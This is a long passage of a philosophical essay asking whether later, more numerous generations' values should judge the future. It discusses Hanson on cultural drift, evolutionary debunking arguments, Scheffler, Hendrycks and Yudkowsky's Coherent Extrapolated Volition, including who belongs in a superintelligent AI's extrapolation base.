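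Hanson's historical claim is probably correct in outline, but it doesn't tell us how to judge future changes in values. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith grants that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them, but replies that this proves little, since beings who wanted to maximise suffering would also be glad that nobody had made them different. A better question is whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that we differ from them. Aristotle would be if we could convince him that slavery was wrong. But Hanson says that argument had little to do with the change, so Aristotle might understand our world completely and still be horrified, and Carlsmith wonders why anyone would take comfort in that.

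A reader of Overcoming Bias objects to the word "descendants" and asks whether people would mind if a single family from another culture became the ancestors of everyone on Earth. Our own great-grandchildren may have strange values, but we expect them to have been close to us at some stage. The pipers' descendants are unrelated to most of the people they replace.

### Drift without selection

Hanson fears that selection among cultures has become too weak, which is almost the reverse of Bostrom's worry. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he calls cultural change "drift" when it neither follows an evolved programme nor comes from some cultures winning out over others. He compares this with companies, whose internal cultures usually get worse over time. Industries improve anyway, mainly because good companies replace bad ones.

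*Our Big Oops* (2025) applies this to whole societies. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease soon destroyed those that adopted harmful customs. Since then they have merged into a few hundred national cultures and, Hanson thinks, into a single elite culture shared across the world. That culture is so rich and peaceful that it faces little selection pressure. Its most admired members are activists who change its values for reasons unrelated to survival. Business practices still improve because a single firm can try something new, but norms about family or religion are harder to test because neighbours punish people who break them.

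Hanson sees falling birth rates as the clearest result. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* (2026) he predicts that world population will start to fall in about thirty years, about thirty years before the UN projects, and that innovation will then slow to a stop. Meanwhile the Amish and the Haredim, two strict religious communities, are doubling every twenty years. At that rate a group of one million would pass eight billion in about 260 years. He compares them to the early Christians, who he says took over the Roman Empire by doubling at the same pace for three centuries.

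The comparison between Christianity and the Amish is weaker than it looks, because Christianity grew largely by conversion, while the Amish grow by having children and keeping them. A commenter in the discussion *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* doubts that the Amish would stay the same if they became numerous, and suggests they might rediscover liberal values. This challenges the assumption that children faithfully inherit their parents' values. A group that doubles every twenty years grows by about 3.5% a year, so it can lose many of its young people and still expand. But a small community that lives apart may find it much easier to keep its children than a large one that has to run hospitals and armies.

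Hanson forecast explosive growth in 2023 and decline in 2025, but in both forecasts later people have values unlike ours. He can accept the first and fear the second because he judges a culture by whether it is adaptive, meaning that it helps its members survive and spread. He warns that "maladaptive lineages go away", and that anyone who hopes to achieve something through descendants needs to have some. People who want democracy, gender equality or open inquiry to last should therefore try to combine them with cultures that have many children.

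That is sensible advice for someone who already values democracy, but it doesn't show that cultures without democracy would be better if they lasted longer. One reader similarly commented on the blog that values are the standards people use to decide what they want more of, so it is unclear what it would mean for the standards themselves to be maladaptive. We can answer that a value is maladaptive if its holders die out, but this only predicts what will happen to the value and doesn't settle whether the value is good.

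Hanson's recent proposals go further. In *The End Of Culture* he wants people to replace accidental selection with deliberate steering, and he thinks the hardest step will be getting them to value adaptation more. Markets could estimate a small group's evolutionary success, and its leaders would gain or lose their jobs as the estimate rose or fell. If piping a river made room for more families, leaders would have an incentive to pipe it. *Cultural Scope* (2026) suggests the gentler remedy of leaving fewer matters to the largest cultures so that more customs can vary locally. In a 2026 post on earlier advocates of deliberate cultural evolution, Hanson complains that one of them, David Sloan Wilson, wants a world government to maximise welfare without explaining how that fits with maximising adaptation. The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who hopes that maximising adaptation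 will produce welfare.

### Debunking the selected majority

If the pipers are a majority only because their ancestors had more children, they would have been a majority whether or not piping rivers was a good idea. Their agreement is then no better evidence than the opinions of the original 1%, much as a trillion copies of one digital mind count as one judge.

Sharon Street gave the best-known general argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She aims it at realists, who believe some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. Evolution has strongly influenced what we value, and realists have to explain how that influence relates to the truth. They can say there is no relation, but then it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had pushed us towards the right values. Or they can say our ancestors did better because they grasped moral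 truths.

Street thinks the second answer is bad science, because there is a simpler explanation. Creatures who saw a hungry child as a reason to find food left more descendants than creatures who didn't care. This explains why we care, whether or not there is an independent truth about what we owe to children. But to explain why it helped our ancestors to believe that a tiger was near, we have to mention the tiger.

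Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if humans had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Even if a trillion such women agreed, most of us would not take their number as a reason to reconsider whether killing one's brothers is wrong.

But selection produced our values too. We love our children, resent cheats and fear disgrace at least partly because ancestors who felt this way left more descendants. We can't use this history to dismiss the pipers' values without discrediting our own. Street's conclusion applies to everyone. She thinks we should give up realism and accept that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value it, though she doesn't think we should stop valuing things.

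The symmetry answers the charge that later people are worse judges than we are, but it doesn't support the argument from numbers. If my clock and a thousand of my neighbour's have all stopped, his are no less reliable than mine, but having a thousand of them doesn't help him tell the time.

Selection may also have shaped some values more than others. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that impartial concern for everyone, including distant strangers, is hard to explain as an evolutionary advantage, and that debunking arguments therefore don't undermine it. People who keep their rivers wild in the growth example are in a similar position, because their view leaves them with less land and perhaps fewer children. Something other than reproductive success must sustain the view, perhaps a good reason or perhaps only habit.

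If Hanson is right that selection has been weak for a century or more, it has shaped the values now common in rich countries less than it shaped peasant values or would shape those of a future Amish majority. A commenter on his blog thinks that much of what Hanson calls drift is a shift from irrational norms to rational ones, which became possible once societies no longer needed the old norms to survive. This is plausible in some cases, since a society without famines can more safely question whether its harsher rules make sense. But a society under no pressure can also follow fashion, and we can't tell which is happening from the weakness of selection alone.

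### Does selection favour cooperation or truth?

Some philosophers accept that selection shaped our values but deny that this discredits them. In *Evolution and Moral Intuition*, a post on his blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan considers the rule that we should suspend judgement on every belief that would help our genes whether or not it was true. He calls the rule tempting but absurd. It would require us to suspend judgement on nearly every moral outlook, since nearly all of them approve of staying alive.

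David Enoch offered realists a more precise answer in 2010. His argument assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours creatures who value what helps them survive, so it will tend to give them some true beliefs about value even though it is not aimed at the truth. Critics say that Enoch assumes a moral truth to defend our knowledge of moral truths. Even if we grant the assumption, it supports only the values closest to survival, such as concern for health and children. It doesn't help us judge whether keeping a wild river is worth giving up the houses that could be built in its place.

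Selection has also tended to favour cooperation. Groups whose members cheat and rob one another usually do worse than groups whose members don't. An article published by the American Humanist Association argues that evolution oriented us towards moral community, because people who took part gained protection and help that others missed. If morality is largely about living together, people may acquire some of it through competition. Later majorities would probably agree with us about promises and fair dealing, however they became majorities.

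But selection favours cooperation only where it helps a group compete. A group can be loyal to its own members and cooperate very effectively in enslaving its neighbours. By Hanson's account, the pressures that turned foragers into farmers gave people more religion, self-control and children, but also more war and domination, while democracy and gender equality were rare. Anyone who thinks selection leads to moral truth must either accept all of these values or explain why it produced true beliefs about promises and false ones about conquest. That explanation would have to appeal to some standard other than competitive success.

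Selection is a better guide to facts than to values. If a group that piped its rivers wrongly believed the pipes were safe, and the lead in them made children ill, the group would not keep growing for long. A group that has lasted a thousand years with piped rivers has shown that people can live that way, but this doesn't settle whether wild rivers matter.

Conversions may be better evidence than headcounts. In the example where 0.5% of pipers came to favour wild rivers each year and nobody switched the other way, the pipers' share of the population still rose for centuries. If the converts knew both ways of life and had no special incentive to switch, their choices would be better evidence than that rising share. *Hanson-Caplan*, Caplan's post introducing a conversation between the two economists, contains the same contrast. Caplan thinks Western culture is winning because it is better,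 while Hanson expects insular religious groups to replace it, which they would do mainly by having more children. But people can also switch for bad reasons, such as money, status or convenience.

### Being counted without being right

People's claim to be counted does not depend on how there came to be so many of them. A woman gets one vote however many children her grandparents had. If 58% of the country wants to pipe its rivers in 500 years' time, and the country decides such things by majority vote, the pipers may win fairly. The others would have a right to protest, and perhaps a constitutional right to keep some rivers of their own, but they could not disqualify the winners because of how they became the majority.

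The river people also wouldn't have to agree with the winners. Losing voters often accept election results without concluding that they were wrong, and the river people could accept the pipes as legal and binding while regretting them.

Giving larger groups more say may also affect which values spread. If the pipers' votes win them subsidies for large families, their share of the population will grow faster, which will win them more subsidies. Digital minds could increase their share within months by copying themselves, which is why Shulman and Bostrom thought a copy might have to share its original's vote. With ordinary births, the process takes centuries and children can reject their parents' values, so there is much less reason to interfere with anyone's vote.

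People in a majority are entitled to be counted even if the majority grew unjustly. Suppose the pipers became a majority by driving the river people off their land and letting them starve. The pipers' great-grandchildren did none of this, and they are entitled to votes like anyone else. But when they vote 95% to 5% that things turned out for the best, the people most likely to disagree are missing from the electorate.

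## May the living judge the future by their own values?

When later generations approve of how things turned out, the people who would have objected are no longer there to do so. We will not be there in 2300 either, but we can compare possible futures now, and the obvious way to do so is by our own values. Some philosophers think this is entirely proper, while others think it would let every generation mistake its own customs for the moral law.

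### Successors who share our values

Martin Golding, a legal philosopher, argued in "Obligations to Future Generations" (1972) that we have obligations only to members of our moral community. Contemporaries can form such a community by agreement, or by living under arrangements that benefit them all. Distant generations can belong to ours only if we can recognise what they want as good, so they must share our conception of the good life, or something close to it. Golding doubted that we could know whether remote generations will. He asked what we should want for a "Programmed Man", made to order, who keeps his finger on a button that stimulates the pleasure centre of his brain. He concluded that we should mainly concern ourselves with the next few generations, and that if we owe anything to distant ones, it may be not to plan for them.

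On Golding's view, a future majority with very different values has no authority over us, however large it is. But his argument also implies that we owe these people nothing, which is hard to believe. Someone in 2300 who rejects everything we value will still fall ill if we poison her water. Golding is more convincing when he argues that we need not help her achieve things we think worthless.

Samuel Scheffler also starts from present values, but he uses them to explain why we should care about our successors. *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) gives four kinds of reasons: we love humanity, our own projects would lose much of their point if nobody came after us, we want the things we value to last, and we depend on later people to give our activities meaning just as they depend on us for their circumstances. These reasons all begin with attachments we already have, and Scheffler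 argues that nobody could spread such attachments evenly over time, because we can only become attached to things we have some acquaintance with. We can't love novels that nobody has written as we love *Middlemarch*.

He builds on G. A. Cohen's defence of a bias towards valuable things that already exist. Cohen compared adding something worth 5 units of value without destroying anything with adding something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5. A utilitarian would be indifferent, since each adds 5 units overall. Cohen thought every sane person is at least somewhat reluctant to destroy the existing thing. So we could reasonably regret losing a wild river even if something better replaced it.

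This is a good reason to preserve rivers, but it does not support a verdict on the future. Scheffler distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. A woman may cherish a rug that has been in her family for generations, and have reasons to look after it that nobody else has, without thinking her neighbour's rug any worse. Our attachment to wild rivers similarly gives us a reason to keep them and to be sad if they disappear, but it does not show that people who are equally attached to their pipes have made the world worse. Greaves, reviewing the book, objected that Scheffler seems to describe what we care about rather than show that we ought to care about it.

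Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, turns partiality of this kind into a formula. An agent judges an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being, after multiplying each person's well-being *w* by her connectedness *c* to the agent:

*S* = *c*₁*w*₁ + *c*₂*w*₂ + …

Connectedness is roughly how much of an agent's memories, values and relationships a person carries. The agent can also be a community, and people who carry the same part of what makes it up divide the credit for that part. Hendrycks argues that connectedness fades over time because each generation passes on only some of what it received. On this view, people a million years from now would be "moral strangers", so their numbers would not overwhelm the claims of the living.

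Suppose, with invented figures, that the 8.2 billion people now alive carry our whole pattern and have an average well-being of 10, which gives a total of 10. Three-tenths of the pattern is what any human being would carry, such as our common biology. Now add a hundred trillion strangers who share only that part and have an average well-being of 1. Because they are nearly everyone who carries the shared part, its value depends almost entirely on their well-being. They contribute 0.3 × 1 and we contribute 0.7 × 10, so the total falls to about 7.3. With ten times as many strangers, it would still be about 7.3. If the hundred trillion had a well-being of 20, it would rise to about 13. On this formula, the strangers' well-being matters a good deal, but adding more of them beyond a certain point makes almost no difference.

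The formula counts only their well-being, not their opinions. Its result also depends heavily on whose pattern we start from. A community of slaveholders has memories, loyalties and institutions too, and the people it has shipped from another continent share very little of them. Hendrycks points out that a low weight is not zero, so great suffering among strangers can still count for a lot. But the slaveholders' calculation would discount the suffering they cause.

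Carlsmith defends judging by one's own values with less reliance on history and membership. In an essay on metaethics, he imagines discovering that the true morality requires us to maximise helium. Most of us would not start caring about helium, and a standard with no connection to anything we care about seems to have little claim on us. It would be odd if a hundred trillion people who wanted helium could create that connection by their number alone.

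Carlsmith thinks people can prefer their own values without treating everyone else's as a threat. In "Being nicer than Clippy", named after an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips, he points out that human values include tolerance, respect for boundaries and fairness toward people who want different things. Someone who loves wild rivers may also value other people's freedom to run theirs through pipes. But in "An even deeper atheism", he argues that the usual reasons for distrusting an AI's values also apply to other humans, because small differences between people could become enormous if each could remake the world. So a person who trusts only her own values can't assume that other living people share them.

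### The same licence for slaveholders

If we may judge the future by our own values, our ancestors could judge us by theirs. The forum essay *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* imagines that people in the nineteenth century had the power to shape our world. They might have locked in their gender roles, colonial hierarchies and treatment of animals, and we would have found their idea of a flourishing life suffocating. The essay asks why we should assume we are wiser than they were. In Yudkowsky's example, the ancient Greeks would have told a superintelligent AI to optimise for glorious deaths in battle.

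The objection is a decisive reason not to let the living settle the future by their own values, but a weaker reason not to let them judge it. A slaveholder in 1800 who foresaw our world might have thought it ruined, but his verdict would not bind us. We disagree with him because we think he was wrong about slavery, not because he had no right to hold views about the twenty-first century. Similarly, Hanson's complaint that every generation would have voted down its own future is an objection to giving a generation that vote, not to its judging the future.

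The forum essay recommends that the living act as gardeners rather than architects, preventing collapse and keeping possibilities open without deciding what will grow. This is sensible, but keeping possibilities open still requires the living to apply a value of their own. The essay describes possible descendants who think the best life is one spent plugged into a pod, in a simulated world with an AI companion. If they also raised their children in pods and dismantled the exits, anyone who wanted to keep possibilities open would have to object, on the grounds that people should be able to change their minds.

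The slaveholder was sure of himself too, and if we say only that he was wrong and we are right, he could have said the same about us. We need a reason to distrust his values that does not depend on when he lived or how many people agreed with him. One is that he believed false things about the people he enslaved. Others are that he never had to listen to them and that he profited from not thinking too hard about what he was doing. We probably have faults of the same kind, so a standard that corrected for his ought to correct for ours.

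### Overruling a will that does not exist yet

The forum essay calls the assumption that we know best "cosmic-scale paternalism". Paternalism usually means overriding what someone wants for her own good, and people in 2300 do not want anything yet. Bengtson argues that we can still be paternalistic towards them. He imagines Lola, a patriot who believes that a good life must include military service. As soon as she learns she is pregnant, she signs her future child, Kim, up for a year in the army at nineteen, with no way out, because she fears that Kim would otherwise choose to travel.

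Under Gerald Dworkin's definition, which Bengtson applies, a paternalist interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he believes it will be good for her. Lola meets all three conditions. Kim had no will to override when Lola signed the form, but will have one when the army comes. Kim's complaint is as strong as if Lola had signed the form the day before the army came.

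Bengtson adds that a paternalist need not know whom she is overruling. For example, a generation might write limits into its constitution because it does not trust its successors to choose wisely. He thinks that deciding such matters without the people who will be subject to them seems wrong both because it is paternalistic and because it is undemocratic. The non-identity problem does not weaken the charge of paternalism, because even if a conscription law changes who is born, whoever turns nineteen will have to serve.

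The definition also shows that much of our concern for the future is not paternalistic. Suppose we protect a river with a treaty that is very hard to repeal. If we do it because we think people in 2300 will be better off beside a wild river, whatever they say, we are treating them as Lola treated Kim. If we do it for the sake of the fish, the treaty doesn't meet the third condition, so it isn't paternalistic. Later people might still complain that we made a decision that was rightly theirs, but not that we treated them as children.

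### What we would want if we knew better

Idealised values offer a way to correct for the slaveholder's faults and our own. In the best-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argues that a superintelligent AI whose makers could give it any goal should do what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured longer together.

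Yudkowsky's simplest case concerns a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. In a clear sense Fred wants box B, and a helpful friend would not just hand him A. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If Fred understood himself better and his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred really wants. The Roman landowner might likewise have condemned slavery if he had understood his slaves' lives and his own motives.

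Yudkowsky's proposal is that the AI should act only where many people's idealised wishes agree, with more weight given to wishes that are strong and settled. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a firm one held by 10%. Preventing an outcome should take less agreement than bringing one about. Where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not made yet, the AI should leave the options open. So if half of us would love wild rivers on reflection and half would not care, it should probably keep some wild and wait.

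Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on an AI safety wiki, explains how this is supposed to answer the symmetry objection. If the Greeks had built a superintelligence, they should have told it to work out what they would want with more facts, more arguments and more self-knowledge, rather than giving it the values they already had. If they had looked at the answer before letting the AI act on it, they might have been appalled to find no glorious deaths in it and tempted to cancel the project, but that is when they should have trusted the procedure.

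But the idealised Greeks, like Carlsmith's Aristotle, might know every fact and argument and still prefer their own world. Idealising people removes the mistakes they would recognise as mistakes, and we don't know how much of our disagreement with the Greeks would remain.

### Whose values go in

An AI that idealised everyone's values would first need to know who counts as "everyone". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the beings it includes the extrapolation base, and asked whether they should include fetuses, people with severe dementia, the dead, people not yet born, animals and digital minds. One option he mentioned was to start with the adults alive at the time and let their idealised selves decide whether to add anyone. He thought the exact boundary might not matter much, because there are relatively few borderline cases. That is plausible for fetuses, but if a hundred trillion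 people are still to come, whether to include them could matter more than everything else about the procedure.

The designers also cannot leave this decision to the AI. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, quotes Seth Baum's point that they have to decide for themselves whose views count, how to identify those views, and how to combine them. Someone who only wants a standard for judging the future must make the same three decisions.

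Yudkowsky's base is all living humans. On Arbital, he explains why he would not add other mammals, every intelligent being in the universe, or the dead. He does not discuss the unborn separately, but we can ask whether his reasons also apply to them.

One reason to start with only the values of living people is that they can correct the omission themselves. If we ought to care about animals, or even to consult what they would want on reflection, our idealised selves will see this and do it. If we include animals at the start and that is a mistake, we may be unable to undo it. The unborn could be included in the same way. If living people would conclude, after enough thought, that later people's values deserve weight in proportion to their number, those values will get that weight.

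This is a fair argument against adding groups in a hurry, but it would support almost any base. Moret draws a comparison with a base of only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. The executive's idealised self might care about the rest of us, but few of us would want to depend on that. Yudkowsky concedes that, by itself, his argument would equally justify including only the people who worked on the project. Leaving people out can also be a permanent mistake, because a group that does not care about outsiders will see nothing to correct.

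How much this matters depends on how much the living care about those they leave out. Moret expects people to show more concern for those who are close and similar to them, and he takes factory farming as evidence of how they treat others. If he is right, our great-grandchildren should do fairly well, but digital minds in the year 12,000 might not.

Yudkowsky also worries that animals made intelligent might have preferences we would regret including, and that many beings elsewhere in the universe may have values as alien to us as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose young eat caterpillars alive. He thinks the dead are less likely to be so strange. People born in the next hundred years will probably be no stranger to us than people who died in the last hundred, but we can't rule out values as alien as the wasp's after a million years or among designed minds.

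However, values are alien only in comparison with other values, in this case ours. If we exclude later people because we might not like what they want, we are already judging the future by our own values, so the argument can't show that we are entitled to.

A more practical obstacle is that we have to start from somebody's mind to work out what she would want on reflection, and the people of 2300 do not exist yet. Moret thinks we could still make a rough, probabilistic estimate of what digital minds that do not exist would want. Perhaps we could, but the estimate would have to cover every population our choices might produce, and those populations may want different things.

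### A line that people can agree on

Yudkowsky argues for giving every living person an equal share mainly because people might otherwise fight over who controls a superintelligence. Equal shares are what game theorists call a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. The physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, has no share, but he cannot object, and the living can still decide to honour his wishes. Animals cannot withdraw their support for the project either.

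The unborn, like Szilard, can't obstruct an agreement. But Yudkowsky includes young children, tribes who have never heard of AI, and any frozen patients whom doctors could one day revive, although they can't obstruct one either. He argues that ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead, that these people will be present in the resulting future, and that their relatives might take offence if they were left out. He adds that including them keeps the rule about whom to include simple.

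Most of this also applies to people who will be born next year. They will live in that future for longer than almost anyone alive today, and their parents may well be offended if they are left out. About 356,000 babies are born every day. If the group whose wishes count were fixed at midnight, it would include a baby born at eleven that night and exclude her cousin born two hours later. Any simple cutoff produces cases like this, as a voting age does. But someone who turns eighteen just after an election can vote in the next one, while people left out of a fixed group whose wishes guided a superintelligence might not get another chance.

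A commenter on Arbital doubts that the line around living people stands out at all. The commenter imagines that Alice wants equal weight for each living person, while Bob wants it for every creature whose values one could extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, prefers weight in proportion to present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants to include everyone who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, thinks weight should go to the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter thinks none of these proposals is so natural that the other four people couldn't argue with it.

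The commenter adds that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the obvious method is to give each person just enough influence that she has no reason to cause trouble. Researchers, investors and regulators would then get much more than an equal share, and the unborn, who can't cause trouble, would get nothing. The reply that there will be plenty for everyone may satisfy people who only want pleasant lives, but it is less satisfying to people who care how the world goes.

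If the alternative is a war over superintelligence, a birth-date cutoff that people will accept is very valuable, even if it is unfair to babies born just after it. But the cutoff settles only whose agreement we need now, not whose values are the right standard for judging the year 12,000.

### Asking the future directly

Arbital gives two reasons why the simpler approach of predicting what people will think in a thousand years and adopting their opinion fails. The AI that made the forecast would also change what people came to think. And if it did nothing, people might by then have accidentally reduced themselves to permanent bliss while trying to modify their own brains. Yudkowsky's remedy resembles Karnofsky's test for moral progress because it relies only on changes that come from better knowledge, fuller argument or self-understanding.

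The argument applies to any generation that can affect what its successors believe, with or without an AI. It defeats the idea that we should adopt whatever later people happen to think, but not the idea that we should include what they would think on reflection, since reflection ought to undo the accident with the brains. Yudkowsky says that if our descendants would predictably want something else a million years from now, we ought to take that into account too, but he does not say how much weight it should have against what the living would want.

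He also denies that an idealised majority is always right. He imagines a case in which 90% of humanity, even after reflection, would be happy to live in a world where people could own artificial minds as slaves, as long as they were among the owners. To guard against this, he suggests a single yes-or-no vote on the result, based on the idealised values of the project's contributors. If they vote no, the AI tries again, leaving out every part of anyone's idealised will that would care nothing for other people's wishes or welfare if it had unchecked power. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down.

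Yudkowsky thinks the people this rule leaves out could hardly complain, because they would have done the same to others. The rule could apply to generations as well as individuals. It would exclude a future majority of slaveholders, however large, and any living people who would use a superintelligence to please themselves and leave later people to suffer. It would not exclude people who cared about later generations' health and freedom but disagreed with them about rivers.

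### Adding people as they arrive

Moret argues that the base should include every present and future being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. He admits that the simplest way to do this would be a disaster. An AI that tried to satisfy the idealised wishes of everyone it expected to exist after it acted could succeed by filling the world with easily pleased minds, like those Shulman and Bostrom describe.

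Moret proposes a base that grows. At any moment the AI acts on the idealised wishes of those who exist, and when new beings come into existence, it adds them and recalculates. The people already in the base decide whom to create, knowing that whoever they create will join them. Moret thinks they would therefore avoid creating huge numbers of button-pressers.

The growing base solves the problem of the babies born at one in the morning, and it gives people in 2300 a full say once they are alive. But it also gives each generation a motive to create only people who agree with it. River lovers who knew that their successors could overrule them might prefer successors who loved rivers, or fewer successors. Under a fixed base they would have no such motive, because later people could not outvote them. The growing base also doesn't settle how the living should judge futures they won't be part of,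 because when we compare a wild world with a piped one, the base contains only our own values.

Moret's main worry is that an AI that consulted only humans might cause or allow enormous suffering among animals and digital minds, because humans might not care enough to prevent it. His base would include new victims as soon as they existed, and they would want the suffering to stop. That is a strong reason to protect them, but we can protect them without giving their values a say. As Yudkowsky points out about animals, we can care about a creature's welfare without extrapolating its wishes. A rule against creating minds that suffer would help them sooner, because it would apply before they existed.

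### When the choice of base matters

If all human beings, living and unborn, would agree about rivers once their values were idealised, we could consult any of them and get the same answer. The choice of base matters only if their idealised values differ. The table assumes that 8.2 billion people are alive, that a hundred trillion are still to come, that each person's view counts equally, and that we leave the matter open if a group is evenly split.

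| The living, on reflection | Later people, on reflection | Verdict if only the living count | Verdict if everyone counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| For wild rivers | For wild rivers | Wild | Wild |
| For wild rivers | For pipes | Wild | Pipes |
| Evenly split | For pipes | Left open | Pipes |
| For wild rivers | Evenly split | Wild | In effect left open |

The groups need not be unanimous. If 70% of the living and 30% of later people would favour wild rivers on reflection, the figure for everyone would be 30.003%. When later people outnumber the living by this much, counting everyone gives almost the same result as counting only later people.

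Arbital compares idealising values with physics, where two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to let experiments decide. The comparison works because the electron has a mass, and a careful experiment will find the same one whoever runs it. If there is a moral truth that everybody would reach by reflecting, idealising will also give the same answer whoever's values we start from (the extrapolation base). Otherwise, the choice of base may determine the answer.

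*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that we should expect only limited convergence in values. People now agree that things like health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people with quite different ultimate aims can agree about them. A hedonist and someone who thinks we should get what we prefer both want hospitals. With enough technology, however, the hedonist might work towards undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences in it, which would appall the other.

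People also conform because it is in their interest. In the nineteenth century the Mormon Church treated polygamy as part of its religion. The United States government put heavy pressure on the church, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation that the practice should stop. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If such agreement depends on outside pressure, we can't assume that it would survive private reflection by people who had nothing to fear.

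Nobody has yet reflected for very long, so people whose values are similar now may diverge with more reflection. Forethought compares people to walkers who set out from the same spot and are bound to be close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but may not be after a hundred miles. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree are about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and nearly three kilometres apart after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advisers could help everyone reflect much further, but each person would still start with her own convictions and decide for herself which arguments were persuasive.

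The essay supports this conclusion whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, the correct view will probably seem very strange to most people, who may learn it and remain unmoved, or avoid learning it. If there are none, and what is right for each person depends on what she would want on reflection, people have too many details to settle for everyone to reach the same answers. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what well-being is, which experiences have the most of it, and which kinds of minds produce it with the fewest resources.

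The method of reflection is not fully specified either. People may differ over whether to give up an intuition or the simple principle it conflicts with, and over whether to keep following an argument once they no longer recognise themselves. Carlsmith argues that no single way of idealising a person's values is obviously the authoritative one, so in the end people may have to choose which idealised version of themselves to trust. Forethought suspects that many people would not trust any of them. In its example, a woman buying her partner a birthday present may strongly suspect that after years of earnest reflection she would be unable to justify spending the money on him rather than on a stranger, but she will probably buy it anyway.

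These arguments are more persuasive about fine details than about large ones. Two people's values can differ greatly without either person accepting slavery. Knowing more facts, and knowing what a practice is like for those subjected to it, may rule out many views for nearly everyone, even if some disagreement remains. The choice of base might then matter little for whether later people may own slaves, but a great deal for whether they should keep wild rivers.

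If the values of the living diverged as widely as Forethought expects, the living would also have less reason to regard later people as outsiders. If I love rivers, my idealised values might be closer to those of someone in 2300 who also loves them than to those of my neighbour who does not. The living would hold many different outlooks, and some of the people who shared mine would not have been born yet.

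Forethought puts more hope in compromise than in agreement. If one group wanted a fairly ordinary good life and another wanted as much happiness as possible, the first could have the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies we can reach, and both might get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought calls such bargains moral trade. In a smaller example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and each thinks the world is better for it. People not yet born have nothing to offer in such a trade and can't refuse a bad one. If the living made these trades among themselves, they would have to set aside a share for later people without getting anything in return.
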